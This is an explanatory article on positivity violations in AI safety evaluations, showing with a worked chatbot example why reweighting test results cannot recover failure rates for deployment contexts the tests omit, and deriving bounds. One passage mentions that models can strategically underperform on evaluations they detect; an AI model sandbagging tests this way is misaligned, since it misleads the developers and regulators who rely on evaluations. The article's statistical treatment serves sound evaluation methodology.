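# Positivity violations: when AI safety evaluations omit contexts found in deployment

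## Evaluation sets, deployment traffic and the positivity assumption

A safety evaluation runs an AI system on a set of test cases and measures how often it does something it should not, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting a file nobody asked it to delete. Developers, regulators and customers mostly want to know how often this happens in real use. That rate can differ from the test rate just because people use the system for a different mix of things than the testers tried. The standard statistical correction is to give some test results more weight than others. It works only if every kind of use that occurs in deployment also occurs in the tests, a condition called positivity.

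Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 conversations, some in English and some in Spanish, and then releases it. Some months later, the company connects the same model to its customers' files, and people start using it as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself, here by opening, changing and deleting documents. If the tests included too little Spanish, the company can correct for that by giving the Spanish results more weight. It can't do the same for file editing, because the tests didn't include any.

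The 1,000 conversations are the evaluation set. The deployment log records real use of the released system, though the company has usually removed some material before anyone analyses the log. A context is a combination of features of a use that may affect how often the system fails: the language, the available tools, the type of prompt, the type of user. English chat without tools is one context, and editing files in Spanish is another. The failure rate in context c, written r(c), is the share of uses in that context in which the system shows a specified unsafe behaviour. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter scoring rule or a different way of provoking the behaviour changes the harm rate for the same model. So r(c) presupposes one definition of failure, which applies to both tests and real use.

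### Correcting a wrong mix

Let p(c) be the share of deployment that context c makes up. The overall failure rate in deployment is then

R = Σ p(c) × r(c),

with the sum running over every context that occurs. This is bookkeeping and assumes nothing. The evaluation has its own mix, q(c), the probability that a test case comes from context c, so the plain percentage of failed tests estimates Σ q(c) × r(c) instead. Where p and q differ, the plain percentage can be too high or too low.

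Suppose that before the file-editing feature arrives, 60% of real conversations are in English and 40% in Spanish, while the testers wrote nine English cases for every Spanish one. With invented results:

| Context | Test cases | Failures | q(c) | p(c) | Weight p(c)/q(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chat | 900 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Spanish chat | 100 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The evaluation finds 15 failures in 1,000 cases, or 1.5%. When each case is weighted by p(c)/q(c), the nine English failures count as six and the six Spanish failures count as 24, for a total of 30 in 1,000, or 3%. Computing R directly gives the same answer: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%. The unweighted figure was half the true one because the chatbot fails more often in Spanish, which the evaluation underrepresents.

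The method works because q(c) cancels, so the weighted evaluation's estimate, Σ q(c) × [p(c)/q(c)] × r(c), equals Σ p(c) × r(c). Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2022), in *Reweighting the RCT for generalization*, show that when the contexts are categories, the procedure is equivalent to computing a result for each category and averaging the results using the target's shares. Their example is a simulated medical trial in which 75% of participants carry a genetic mutation, compared with 30% of the target patients. The treatment works better in carriers, so the raw trial result overstates the average benefit for the target patients. Weights of 0.4 for carriers and 2.8 for everyone else correct the average.

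Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In the chatbot example, one Spanish failure more or less changes the estimate by 0.4 percentage points, while one English failure changes it by less than 0.07. The estimate depends heavily on the 100 Spanish cases out of 1,000, and this dependence grows as the evaluation and deployment mixes diverge.

People have started to propose this kind of reweighting for AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends that benchmark publishers report a deployment-weighted score where they can. For MT-Bench, a small fixed set of chat prompts, it recommends adding prompts as well as reweighting them, which is sensible because reweighting can't cover contexts the set omits. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of weights to correct human ratings of AI outputs. They prove that the cancellation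 still holds when a context is a numerical summary of the text together with the rater's characteristics, rather than a category.

Evaluation prompts and deployment traffic do differ in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, but only about 0.06 against the real queries. The queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble what real attackers type.

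All of this assumes that p(c) is known, which is a limitation because logs only describe past use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what users type next may depend on the model's earlier answers, the interface and the workflow around it, so specifying a distribution does not ensure that future use will follow it. For example, the chatbot company changed its own p(c) when it launched file editing.

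### The two assumptions

A clean test result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for cases like those tested. As Kaur notes, we can infer nothing about deployment from it without an assumption that links the tests to deployment. For weighting, that assumption has two parts.

The first condition, exchangeability, is that within a context, test cases fail as often as real uses do. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, require the relationship between features and outcomes to be the same in both populations. Guerdan and colleagues call this "no concept drift". It can easily fail. If the Spanish test cases are single questions translated from English, while real Spanish speakers hold long conversations full of slang, both count as "Spanish chat" but r(c) differs between them. Matching averages are not enough either.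 Steingrimsson and colleagues give a case in which average outcomes, given the features, match across the two populations but a model's squared error still does not carry over. Similarly, two sets of conversations could have equal average harm scores but different shares above the threshold for unsafe.

Splitting a context more finely often helps, here by separating single questions from long conversations, but it does not fix every violation. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. When they do, being tested changes the outcome in every context, and neither finer splitting nor any choice of weights removes that effect. *Identification strategies for combining an experimental study with external data* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem in epidemiology, called a study engagement effect, in which taking part in a trial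 can change people's behaviour or bring them extra care, apart from anything the treatment does.

The second part is positivity: every context with p(c) above zero must also have q(c) above zero. If the chatbot's use after the new feature arrives is 48% English chat, 32% Spanish chat and 20% file editing, the two chat terms contribute 0.48 × 1% + 0.32 × 6% = 2.4 percentage points. The remaining term is 0.2 × r(file editing). Its weight would be 0.2 divided by zero, and there are no file-editing results to apply it to. Reweighting the chat cases cannot replace those missing results.

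The requirement applies in only one direction, as Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transporting*. An evaluation may contain contexts that never occur in deployment, since they get a weight of zero. The requirement's name varies between papers. Colnet and colleagues call it "support inclusion", while Guerdan and colleagues call it "overlap" and use "positivity" for a separate requirement, that every kind of rater has some chance of finishing the rating task.

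### From treatment comparisons to new populations

Positivity entered epidemiology as a condition for comparing treatments. Without a randomized trial, researchers compare treated and untreated people within groups that are alike in traits such as age and illness, then average over the groups. Each group must therefore contain people who could have received either treatment. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives the example of penicillin for patients with a penicillin allergy. If doctors never prescribe it to them, the average outcome under penicillin in that group is undefined. The paper revisits a 2010 commentary by Westreich and Cole, which distinguished treatments that a group could not have received from treatments that nobody in a particular sample happened to receive. Evaluation sets have the same two kinds of gap, because they exclude some contexts by design and miss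 others by chance.

Around the same time, epidemiologists applied these tools to a different problem. A trial's results can be sound for its participants but misleading about everyone else. Webster-Clark and colleagues quote a 1988 report on a trial of aspirin in US physicians, in which the researchers asked whether the benefit would extend to American men who were not physicians. For a long time, researchers handled such questions with a paragraph of discussion. Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, instead adjusted the results of an HIV treatment trial with 1,156 participants to fit a specified target population. The idea was older, and epidemiology textbooks called it "standardization". In this version, the probability of being in the study, rather than the probability of getting a treatment, has to be above zero.

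This version fits AI evaluation, where test cases correspond to trial participants and deployment to the target population. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transportability without positivity*, describe a case with the same structure as the chatbot's. A clinic wants to know whether offering patients home test kits by text message leads more of them to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. The researchers deliberately created a gap by keeping only the 1,016 men from an existing trial, while 57% of the simulated clinic's patients are women. The clinic's answer is the result for men multiplied by their share of patients, plus the result for women multiplied by theirs. Patient records supply both shares and the trial supplies the result for men, but there are no data on the result for women. Ung and colleagues expect such gaps to be more likely when researchers apply trial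 results to a broader population, because trials often have strict entry criteria.

Steingrimsson and colleagues treat an even closer problem, which involves no treatment comparison. They have a prediction model, a source sample with features and outcomes, and a target sample with features only, and they want to estimate the model's error in the target. An evaluation set with scored results and a deployment log without safety labels have the same form as these source and target samples. Their result concerns how to measure a model's errors, whatever their cause, so it does not require the model to be accurate.

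### Which features need test cases

Positivity has to hold only for the features that exchangeability needs, which are those that affect failure and also differ in distribution between test and deployment. It doesn't require an evaluation to contain every time of day, every brand of phone and every spelling mistake, which no evaluation does. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature associated with higher or lower error a "prediction error modifier". If all the testers used laptops and half the customers use phones, the lack of phones in the evaluation does no harm as long as the device doesn't affect whether the chatbot fails.

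Applied researchers choose features on this basis. *Examining the effect of universal testing and treatment strategies for HIV prevention* extends the results of a large trial to a population of interest by adjusting for characteristics that differed between the two and that the researchers expected to change the effect. In simulations and in theory, Colnet and colleagues find that adding a feature that differs between the populations but does not change the effect increases the variance, sometimes considerably. Precision improves, however, when the added feature changes the effect but has the same distribution in both populations.

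AI evaluation has a somewhat harder task than most trials here. A trial usually estimates a difference between two treatments, so a feature that raises risk equally under both drops out. A failure rate is a level, and nothing drops out of it. Any feature that shifts the rate counts if its distribution differs. (Comparing two models on the same tests is more forgiving, for the same reason.)

Dividing contexts more finely makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy. Ten languages, five sets of tools, six prompt types and four kinds of user make 1,200 contexts, which is more than the number of cases in the chatbot's evaluation. Webster-Clark and colleagues faced this trade-off when they extended the results of a breast cancer trial with 3,871 patients to 46,739 women in a cancer registry. They adjusted for every available characteristic associated with the outcome to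 protect exchangeability, and accepted a greater risk that some combinations would be too rare. If the chatbot company instead defined contexts by language alone, it would file all English-language use, including documents, under "English". Positivity would then formally hold, but the company would be using its 900 English conversations to represent file editing, and exchangeability would fail.

If a feature value occurs in deployment but never in testing, the feature's distribution differs between the two by definition, but analysts still need to find out whether the feature changes the failure rate. They normally do this by comparing error across the feature's values in the source data. In the chatbot's evaluation, the feature "can edit files" is "no" in all 1,000 cases, so there is nothing to compare, and evidence of whether it affects failures has to come from outside the evaluation set.

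## Contexts excluded by design and contexts missed by chance

The chatbot company has no file-editing results because its testers finished before the feature existed. Suppose the company builds a second evaluation set by drawing 1,000 chats at random from a month of real use, and none of them is in Catalan, although a few customers write in it. Both contexts have zero test cases. The absence of file editing is structural, with q(c) equal to zero, because writing another 10,000 cases before the launch would not have covered it. Each random draw had a small chance of picking a Catalan chat, so q(c) is above zero for Catalan and its absence is random.

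In *Positivity*, Zivich and colleagues call these deterministic and stochastic violations. (Some papers, including *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2021), use "practical" for "stochastic".) A deterministic violation is a problem of identification, and a stochastic one is a problem of estimation. A quantity is identified if someone who observed the entire population distribution could calculate it, as Aronow, Robins and colleagues explain in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021). If the company kept repeating its random draw, it would eventually collect enough Catalan chats to estimate their failure rate well, but no amount of repeating the pre-launch testing would produce a file-editing case.

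Errors in the overall failure rate also average out when contexts are missed by chance, but not when they are excluded by design. Suppose Catalan makes up 0.1% of chats and the chatbot fails in every one of them. A random set of 1,000 chats with none in Catalan puts the overall rate 0.1 percentage points too low, and a set with two puts it 0.1 points too high. Over many such sets, these errors cancel. An evaluation without file editing leaves out the same 20% of use every time, so its errors do not cancel.

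### One empty cell

You often can't tell from the finished data which kind of absence occurred. Zivich and colleagues illustrate this with a random sample of 246 people, each of whom may have trait V, trait W, both or neither. Some of them took an action, such as using a medicine. The numbers in brackets are counts of the people who then had the outcome of interest.

| Traits | Took the action | Did not take it |
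|---|---|---|
| V and W | 17 (7) | 50 (18) |
| V only | 38 (9) | 26 (11) |
| W only | 75 (15) | 25 (11) |
| Neither | 15 (7) | 0 |

All 15 people in the sample with neither trait received the action, so the sample contains no information about how such people fare without it. Two populations could have produced this table. In one, people with neither trait cannot go without the action. In the other, each has a 1% chance of going without it, and the sample was "unlucky", as Zivich and colleagues put it. Even in the second population, though, all 15 would receive the action 0.99^15, or 86%, of the time, so the empty cell is very weak evidence about which population the sample came from.

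Telling whether a context was excluded by design or missed by chance requires knowing how the data was produced. If an evaluation set has no Catalan, you can't tell from the test cases alone whether the testers sampled real traffic and happened to miss it, or wrote every case themselves in English and Spanish. You usually can if you also know who wrote or chose the cases, from what source, and when.

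The distinction matters because some remedies work for only one kind of violation. Zivich and colleagues list three options for a deterministic violation: narrow the population that the claim covers, estimate a different quantity (such as upper and lower limits), or assume a mathematical form for the relationship and compute the missing value from it. None of these requires data from the empty cell, so they also work when the cell is empty by chance. For example, the company can limit its claim to English and Spanish chats whether Catalan is missing by design or by chance.

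Collecting more data works only for random absence, since a context with q(c) = 0 has no chance of appearing on any draw. Filling the gap with a statistical model is also risky if the absence is structural. The model that Zivich and colleagues suggest for their table lets V and W each shift the odds of taking the action, but allows no interaction between them. Fitted to the table, it gives people with neither trait about a 6% chance of going without the action. The true chance is 1% in one population and zero in the other. Where it is zero, the model produces a usable weight for people who cannot exist, and the analyst no longer sees the division by zero that would have revealed the problem. More flexible methods don't avoid this. With a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, Zivich and colleagues got estimates close to the simple model's when each final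 group had to contain at least ten people. With a minimum of five, the division by zero could return.

### The chance of missing a context

Suppose a context makes up a share p of traffic and testers draw n uses independently at random. Each draw misses the context with probability 1 − p, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a context with 0.1% of traffic, that probability is about 37% with 1,000 draws and about 0.7% with 5,000. To have a 95% chance of including the context at least once, testers need roughly 3/p draws, or 3,000 for this context and 30,000 for one with 0.01% of traffic.

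Deployment usually includes many rare contexts, and a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss some of them. If 100 contexts each make up 0.1% of traffic, 1,000 random draws will miss about 37 of them, or 3.7% of traffic. Many languages are rare in this way. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of 142,808 chatbot conversations from five platforms, spans 95 languages. English accounts for 61.8% and Japanese for 18.0%, which leaves an average of 0.22% for each of the others. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would miss a language of that average size 11% of the time, and one a quarter as common 58% of the time.

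A combination of features can be rare even when each feature is common. If 5% of users write in a certain language, 5% use a certain tool, 4% are minors, and these features are unrelated, one user in 10,000 has all three. A random sample of 1,000 users would miss that combination about 90% of the time.

The formula also assumes independent draws. If the 1,000 chats come from 100 users with ten chats each, and each user sticks to one language, the sample contains only 100 independent chances to find Catalan. If 0.1% of users speak Catalan, the chance of missing them rises from 37% to 90%. Dependence can be hard to notice. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, simulated probation officers who were more likely to cite an offender if they had just cited the previous one. The true standard error for 100 cases was 0.058, about 50% larger than the 0.038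 given by the usual formula.

Sampling real traffic at random makes coverage largely what *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) calls a "sample-size problem", at least for traffic that passes the paper's filters.

### Written and selected test cases

Few evaluation sets come from random draws of this kind. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that 17.1% used random sampling for some of their items and 7.0% used it for all of them. Even then, the developers had first defined a set of tasks to sample from, which may omit some of what people do in deployment. Developers wrote at least some items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks and reused data from existing benchmarks for 42.6%.

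*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 public safety datasets and found that 70 were written by hand, mostly by the same people who wrote the accompanying papers. People tend to write in languages they know. One dataset covers 106 languages through machine translation, but the other 143 together cover only 31. At least 64 of the 95 languages in ShareChat are therefore missing from all 143.

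A test also excludes contexts that arise only after it is finished. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 public tools that AI agents can call, using data from November 2024 to February 2026. If a context c involves a tool released after the test was finished, q(c) is zero, however many cases the test has.

A larger test set built the same way can have the same gaps. Röttger and colleagues describe HolisticBias, a social bias test that combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptive terms to produce 459,800 cases. Adding another thousand terms would produce many more cases, but none that the 26 templates can't express. Reuse carries such gaps into new datasets, and 34 of the 59 safety datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones.

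Surveys of vaccination in India show how little a larger sample can help. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys with official records from May to September 2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 but did not select respondents by random sampling, and its estimates were off by 37% on average. The smaller one, which had a designed sample with a median size of 2,700, was off by 14%. The larger survey may have reached some of every group, but in the wrong proportions, so this isn't a clear case of structural absence. Still, the researchers had weighted its results, which shows that a large error can remain despite both a large sample and weighting.

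### Cases that a designer might have written

A designer could object that nothing stopped the testers from writing a Catalan case. They might have written one, which would mean that q(c) was above zero and the case was missing by chance.

Every context may in principle have some chance of being included, but a tiny chance is of little use. Zivich and colleagues require the probability to be at least some minimum, ε, rather than just above zero. They count positivity as structurally violated for patients allergic to penicillin, even though doctors occasionally give it to them by mistake. Similarly, if each test case had a one-in-a-million chance of being in Catalan, testers would need about three million cases for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

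We also can't know that the chance was one in a million. Berk and Freedman criticise researchers who study whoever is easiest to reach and then treat those people as a random sample. Their example is a study of women in one domestic violence shelter. To treat these women as a random sample, a researcher has to imagine a population of all the residents that the same social processes might have produced. Nobody can list that population, and nobody drew from it. "Inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," they write. The designer's objection also relies on an imaginary population, all the test cases that the team might have written. Nobody can say what share of them would be in Catalan, so there is no number to put into the formula.

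The objection is stronger when the designer can show how the missing context could have entered the evaluation. If a company recruits crowdworkers in forty countries and lets them choose their language, Catalan has a real chance of appearing, and recruiting more workers is a sensible way to find it. But if three employees write all the cases in English and Spanish, there is no reason to expect Catalan in the next thousand cases.

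Structural absence isn't necessarily permanent. Doctors can't ethically give penicillin to allergic patients to find out what happens, but an AI company can hire a Catalan speaker, which changes the procedure and therefore q(c). *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) closed part of such a gap. Nearly all tests of AI agents were in English, and the standard multilingual tests didn't involve agents, so the two features were rarely tested together. Hofman and colleagues translated 805 agent tasks into eleven languages, which gave 9,660 cases including the English originals. They translated only the instructions, because they expected most deployed agents to work with English documents and tools. A Spanish request about Spanish contracts would still be missing by design.

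### Contexts with a handful of cases

Suppose the chatbot company adds two file-editing cases to its original 1,000. Positivity now holds, but file editing is 20% of use and only 0.2% of the tests, so each of the two cases gets a weight of about 100, and each failure adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. Since the chats contribute 2.4 points, the estimate can only be 2.4%, 12.4% or 22.4%. If file editing fails 10% of the time, the true overall rate is 4.4%, but there is an 81% chance that both cases pass and the company reports 2.4%.

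*Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) uses the term "near violation" for a probability that is very close to zero but not zero. Analysts often check for near violations with the effective sample size, which *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) computes as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each case. Across that paper's 120 comparisons of language models, the effective sample size was typically about 90% of the actual sample size, but in the worst comparison it was 14%. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives the example of 10,000 simulated survey respondents with an effective sample size of only 100 after weighting.

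The chatbot's original 1,000 cases had an effective sample size of 500 when people used the chatbot only for chat. With the two file-editing cases and the new mix of use, the effective sample size falls to 47. If the company deleted those two cases and weighted only the chats, the figure would return to 500, even though the company would know less about its product. A low effective sample size is a useful warning about thin coverage, but a high one doesn't show that the evaluation includes cases from every context.

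Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights. According to *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, capping can make estimates much more stable, but aggressive capping usually adds bias. In the chatbot example, a cap of 10 would cut file editing's contribution to a tenth of its proper size, as if it were 2% of use instead of 20%. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which reuses one benchmark to predict scores on another, treats extreme weights as a sign of a severe violation and recommends making the original benchmark more diverse. For the chatbot company, that means writing more file-editing cases.

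### Many features and continuous features

Even a well-funded evaluation will have empty cells if it records enough features. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that near violations are also hard to avoid. The paper studies strict overlap, which keeps every probability above a fixed minimum and so keeps the weights bounded. If strict overlap holds for k independent features on the same scale, the average difference between the two groups' means can be at most a constant divided by √k. With 100 features, the limit is a tenth of what it is with one. For an evaluation to maintain strict overlap as the number of features grows, its tests must resemble deployment more closely on the average feature, unless the features are strongly correlated.

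Continuous features make the problem worse, because no two cases share the same value. Zivich and colleagues point out that a larger sample doesn't solve this. Analysts have to either group values, and decide how coarsely, or assume that similar values have similar failure rates. As Aronow and colleagues explain, Robins and Ritov proved in 1997 that when the selection probabilities are unknown, no method can guarantee accurate estimates in large samples without a further assumption of this kind.

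That difficulty disappears when the probabilities are known, as in a randomized trial, where researchers set the chance of treatment themselves. Dividing each observed outcome by that chance gives an unbiased estimate of the average even if almost every cell is empty. Aronow and colleagues tested this in simulations, including one that split a single feature into 100 times as many intervals as there were observations, with the probability of treatment alternating between 10% and 90%. Methods that used the true probabilities had much smaller errors.

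An AI company that draws test cases from its deployment log can correct for uneven sampling if it records each conversation's chance of selection. For example, it could sample Catalan chats at ten times the usual rate and give each one a tenth of the usual weight. Weighting can't correct for conversations that the company removed from the log beforehand, because they had no chance of selection.

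## The mathematical argument that no weights recover the missing failure rates

Suppose the chatbot company starts counting only severe failures, which are much rarer. English chat is 70% of use and fails once in 10,000 uses. Spanish chat is 25% of use and fails twice in 10,000. The other 5% is the file-editing agent, which the company has never tested. Suppose also that the company has run enough chat tests to know both chat rates exactly, and knows the exact share of each context from its logs. Any remaining error then comes from the missing context.

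The chats contribute 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.2 failures per 10,000 uses. If the agent fails once in 100 uses, which the company has no way of knowing, it contributes another 0.05 × 100 = 5. The true overall rate is then 6.2 failures per 10,000 uses, and about four-fifths of all failures come from the agent.

### What the weighted estimate leaves out

With each failure scored as 1 and each pass as 0, q(c) cancels as before, and the weighted estimate is on average Σ p(c) × r(c). The sum covers only contexts with q(c) above zero, because a weight has to multiply a test result and an untested context has none. The overall rate R has the same terms plus one for each untested context. The bias, which is the average estimate minus the true rate, is therefore

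bias = −Σ p(c) × r(c), summed over the untested contexts.

In the example, the bias is −5 per 10,000.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove the formula above for systems that recommend products or films, with recommendations in place of contexts. A company has a log of how users responded to its old system's recommendations and wants to predict how they would respond to a new system's. It weights each response by how much more or less often the new system would make that recommendation than the old one did. If the new system recommends films that the old one never did, the prediction leaves out the response to those films. They stress that this error is bias, so techniques for reducing variance don't remove it.

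Analysts often rescale the weights to sum to one. In the example, this divides 1.2 by the tested share, 0.95, and gives about 1.26 per 10,000, which is the failure rate among chats alone. The bias becomes u × (average rate in tested contexts − average rate in untested contexts), or 0.05 × (1.26 − 100) = −4.94. The bias disappears only if the agent fails as often as chats do on average. Sachdeva and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company forbids every recommendation that has no data and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which makes the estimate unbiased for the restricted system. Likewise, 1.26 per 10,000 would be the correct failure rate if the company switched the agent off.

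No other weights would give the true rate either. Positive weights that sum to one produce a weighted average of the English and Spanish rates, which must lie between 1 and 2 per 10,000.

The unrescaled estimate also depends on whether the company counts failures or passes. If it scores passes as 1 and applies the same weights, it gets a pass rate of 94.988%, which implies 501.2 failures per 10,000. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that weighting in effect gives every missing outcome a score of zero. The untested 5% of use is therefore treated as all passes when the company counts failures and as all failures when it counts passes.

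This can reverse a comparison between two products. Suppose the company is deciding whether to release the chatbot with or without the agent, and people would chat in the same proportions either way. Without the agent, the failure rate is 1.26 per 10,000, and the weighted tests estimate it correctly. With the agent, the unrescaled estimate is 1.2, so adding an untested feature makes the product look slightly safer, and more so the more people use it. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that a company choosing systems by their weighted scores can make a large mistake of this kind even with unlimited data. In their illustration, scores run from −1 to 0, and a good system has a true score of −0.1 while a bad one has −0.7. If the log contains none of the actions that make up 60% of the bad system's behaviour, choosing by weighted score may select the bad system.

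### Two worlds with the same data

No method can get more out of the data than a weighted average does. Two hypothetical worlds show why. In both, people use the three contexts in the same proportions, English chat fails once in 10,000 uses, and Spanish chat fails twice in 10,000. The agent never fails in world A and fails every time in world B, so the overall rates are 1.2 and 501.2 failures per 10,000 uses.

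All the test cases are chats, and chats fail equally often in both worlds, so any set of test results is equally probable in worlds A and B. The same is true of the deployment log, provided it records what people did with the system and not whether the system failed. Any method that uses only the tests and the log, whether a weighted average, a neural network or something else, must therefore give the same answer in both worlds. If the method involves randomness, it gives the same distribution of answers.

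But the correct answers differ by 500 per 10,000. A method that reports 1.2 is right in world A and 500 too low in world B. Reporting the midpoint, 251.2, gives an error of 250 in both worlds. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because its errors in the two worlds must add up to at least 500.

The company's data would also be identical in less extreme worlds. If the agent fails once in 10,000 uses in one world and once in 100 in another, the overall rates are 1.25 and 6.2. To tell the worlds apart, the company needs data on the agent's failures or an assumption that rules one world out. Knowing that the chat tests resemble real chats doesn't help, because they do in both worlds.

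More chat tests only make the company more confident in the wrong estimate. A 95% confidence interval around the rescaled estimate would run from about 0.8 to 1.8 per 10,000 with 100,000 test cases in each language, and from about 1.21 to 1.31 with 10 million in each. If the agent fails once in 100 uses, the true rate is 6.2 per 10,000, which is outside both intervals.

### The range of possible rates

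The data do rule out some overall rates. The agent's failure rate must lie between 0 and 1, so if T is the contribution of the tested contexts,

T ≤ R ≤ T + u.

The width of this range is u, the untested share. In the example, T is 1.2 per 10,000 and u is 500 per 10,000, so R lies between 1.2 and 501.2 per 10,000. Each value in this range would result from some possible failure rate for the agent, so narrowing the range requires an assumption. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity "partially identified" when the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value.

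Survey researchers developed these bounds to handle people who don't answer. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, show that the width of the range equals the share of missing answers multiplied by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answer. Failure is scored 0 or 1, so that distance is 1 here. For ratings from 1 to M, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) derives a width of (M − 1) times the missing share. If the company had people rate the harm in each conversation from 1 to 5, not testing the agent would leave a range of 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points for the average rating.

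A width of 5 percentage points may be tolerable for a common outcome. If the tested contexts contributed 20 percentage points, for example, the overall rate would be between 20% and 25%. For a rare failure, the same width makes the upper limit nearly useless. The upper limit is T + u, so it is at least u even if the system passes every test in the tested contexts. Without assumptions, then, the chatbot company can't support a claim that its overall failure rate is below 5%. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, it would need to test contexts covering at least 99.99% of use.

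The lower limit is more useful. The overall rate is at least 1.2 per 10,000, whatever the agent does in the untested contexts. If a regulator allowed only one failure in 10,000, the company would already know that its product breaks the rule. Incomplete tests can therefore show that a system fails too often, but not that it fails rarely enough.

The argument so far applies to contexts that the evaluation could not have included, not to those that a random sample of deployment missed by chance. In the earlier example, 100 contexts each make up 0.1% of traffic, and 1,000 random draws miss about 37 of them. If none of the 1,000 cases fails, the company can say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below about 0.3%, even though 3.7% of traffic is in contexts with no test case. If the system always failed in 37 such contexts, the 1,000 draws would almost certainly have included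 a failure. The company can't reason this way about the agent, because the agent had no chance of being drawn.

One objection to the range is that nobody thinks the agent fails every time. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran had a similar objection to worst-case bounds for surveys, which he considered in 1953 but abandoned because they were often too conservative. Horowitz and Manski note that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey still used such bounds in 1954 to examine the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, and that later researchers did not pursue the idea. Manski revived it for causal questions in 1990.

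I think the objection is right about the upper limit. Someone who had watched the agent complete even a few dozen tasks without failing could reasonably dismiss 501.2. But that would be new evidence about the agent, and none of it would come from the chat tests. The argument also doesn't require the agent to fail every time, since a failure rate of 1% would make the rescaled estimate almost five times too low. Horowitz and Manski defend the bounds as a starting point that people can agree on even when they disagree about assumptions. The company can then use plausible assumptions to narrow the range a great deal, as long as it says what they are.

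### The failure rate that each method implies for the agent

Several standard methods produce a single estimate of the overall failure rate even when a context is missing. Subtracting the tested contexts' contribution from this estimate, then dividing by the untested share of deployment, gives the failure rate the agent would need in the missing context for the estimate to be correct.

Horowitz and Manski did this with an American survey that tried to find out whether 6,812 people had jobs in 1991. Of these, 1,256 (18.4%) gave no answer. Among those who answered, 78.0% were employed, so the employment rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 63.6% to 82.1%. Sampling error moved each end of that range by only about one percentage point. The survey's weights gave an estimate of 79.6%, which is correct only if 86.7% of the people who didn't answer had jobs. Other researchers had found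 that people who dropped out of the survey were less likely to be employed than those who stayed.

The table shows the same calculation for the chatbot. The calculation assumes that half the test cases are English and half Spanish, so the weights are 0.70/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. It also assumes that everyone who uses the agent writes in English. All rates are per 10,000 uses.

| Method | Overall rate reported | Rate implied for the agent |
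|---|---|---|
| Weights, not rescaled | 1.2 | 0 |
| Weights rescaled to sum to one | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Weights clipped at 1, not rescaled | 1.0 | −4 |
| Agent merged with English chat | 1.25 | 1 |
| Doubly robust, with a model that predicts 3 for the agent | 1.35 | 3 |
| True rate, if the agent fails once in 100 uses | 6.2 | 100 |

Clipping, or capping, lowers the English weight here from 1.4 to 1, which removes some of the English failures from the estimate without adding any for the agent. The resulting estimate is below the lowest possible overall rate, so it could be correct only if the agent's failure rate were negative. Horowitz and Manski warn that weighted estimates can fall outside the possible range, whereas filling in each missing answer with a possible value always gives a possible result.

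Merging the agent with English chat creates a single context with 75% of use. Its failure rate is 1 per 10,000 in the tests but would be 7.6 per 10,000 in deployment, because one in 15 of its uses there involves the agent. Zivich and colleagues treat merging categories as a kind of statistical model, since it restricts what the population can look like, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that restriction holds.

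Raking adjusts the weights until the test cases match deployment on one feature at a time, such as the share of each language and then the share of each tool. If no test case involves file editing, no adjustment can bring file editing up to 5%, so the analyst at least notices the problem. Raking hides the gap when each feature appears somewhere in the tests but a combination is missing. Suppose the company tests English chat, Spanish chat and the agent in English, but not the agent in Spanish. Raking can then match both the languages and the tools. Working through the weights shows that it fills in the missing rate as

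r(Spanish agent) = r(Spanish chat) + r(English agent) − r(English chat).

With rates of 2, 100 and 1 per 10,000, the formula gives 101. The formula is correct if switching to Spanish adds the same number of failures for the agent as for chat. If the agent often misreads Spanish file names and deletes the wrong documents, the formula is wrong, and the three sets of tests would not reveal the error.

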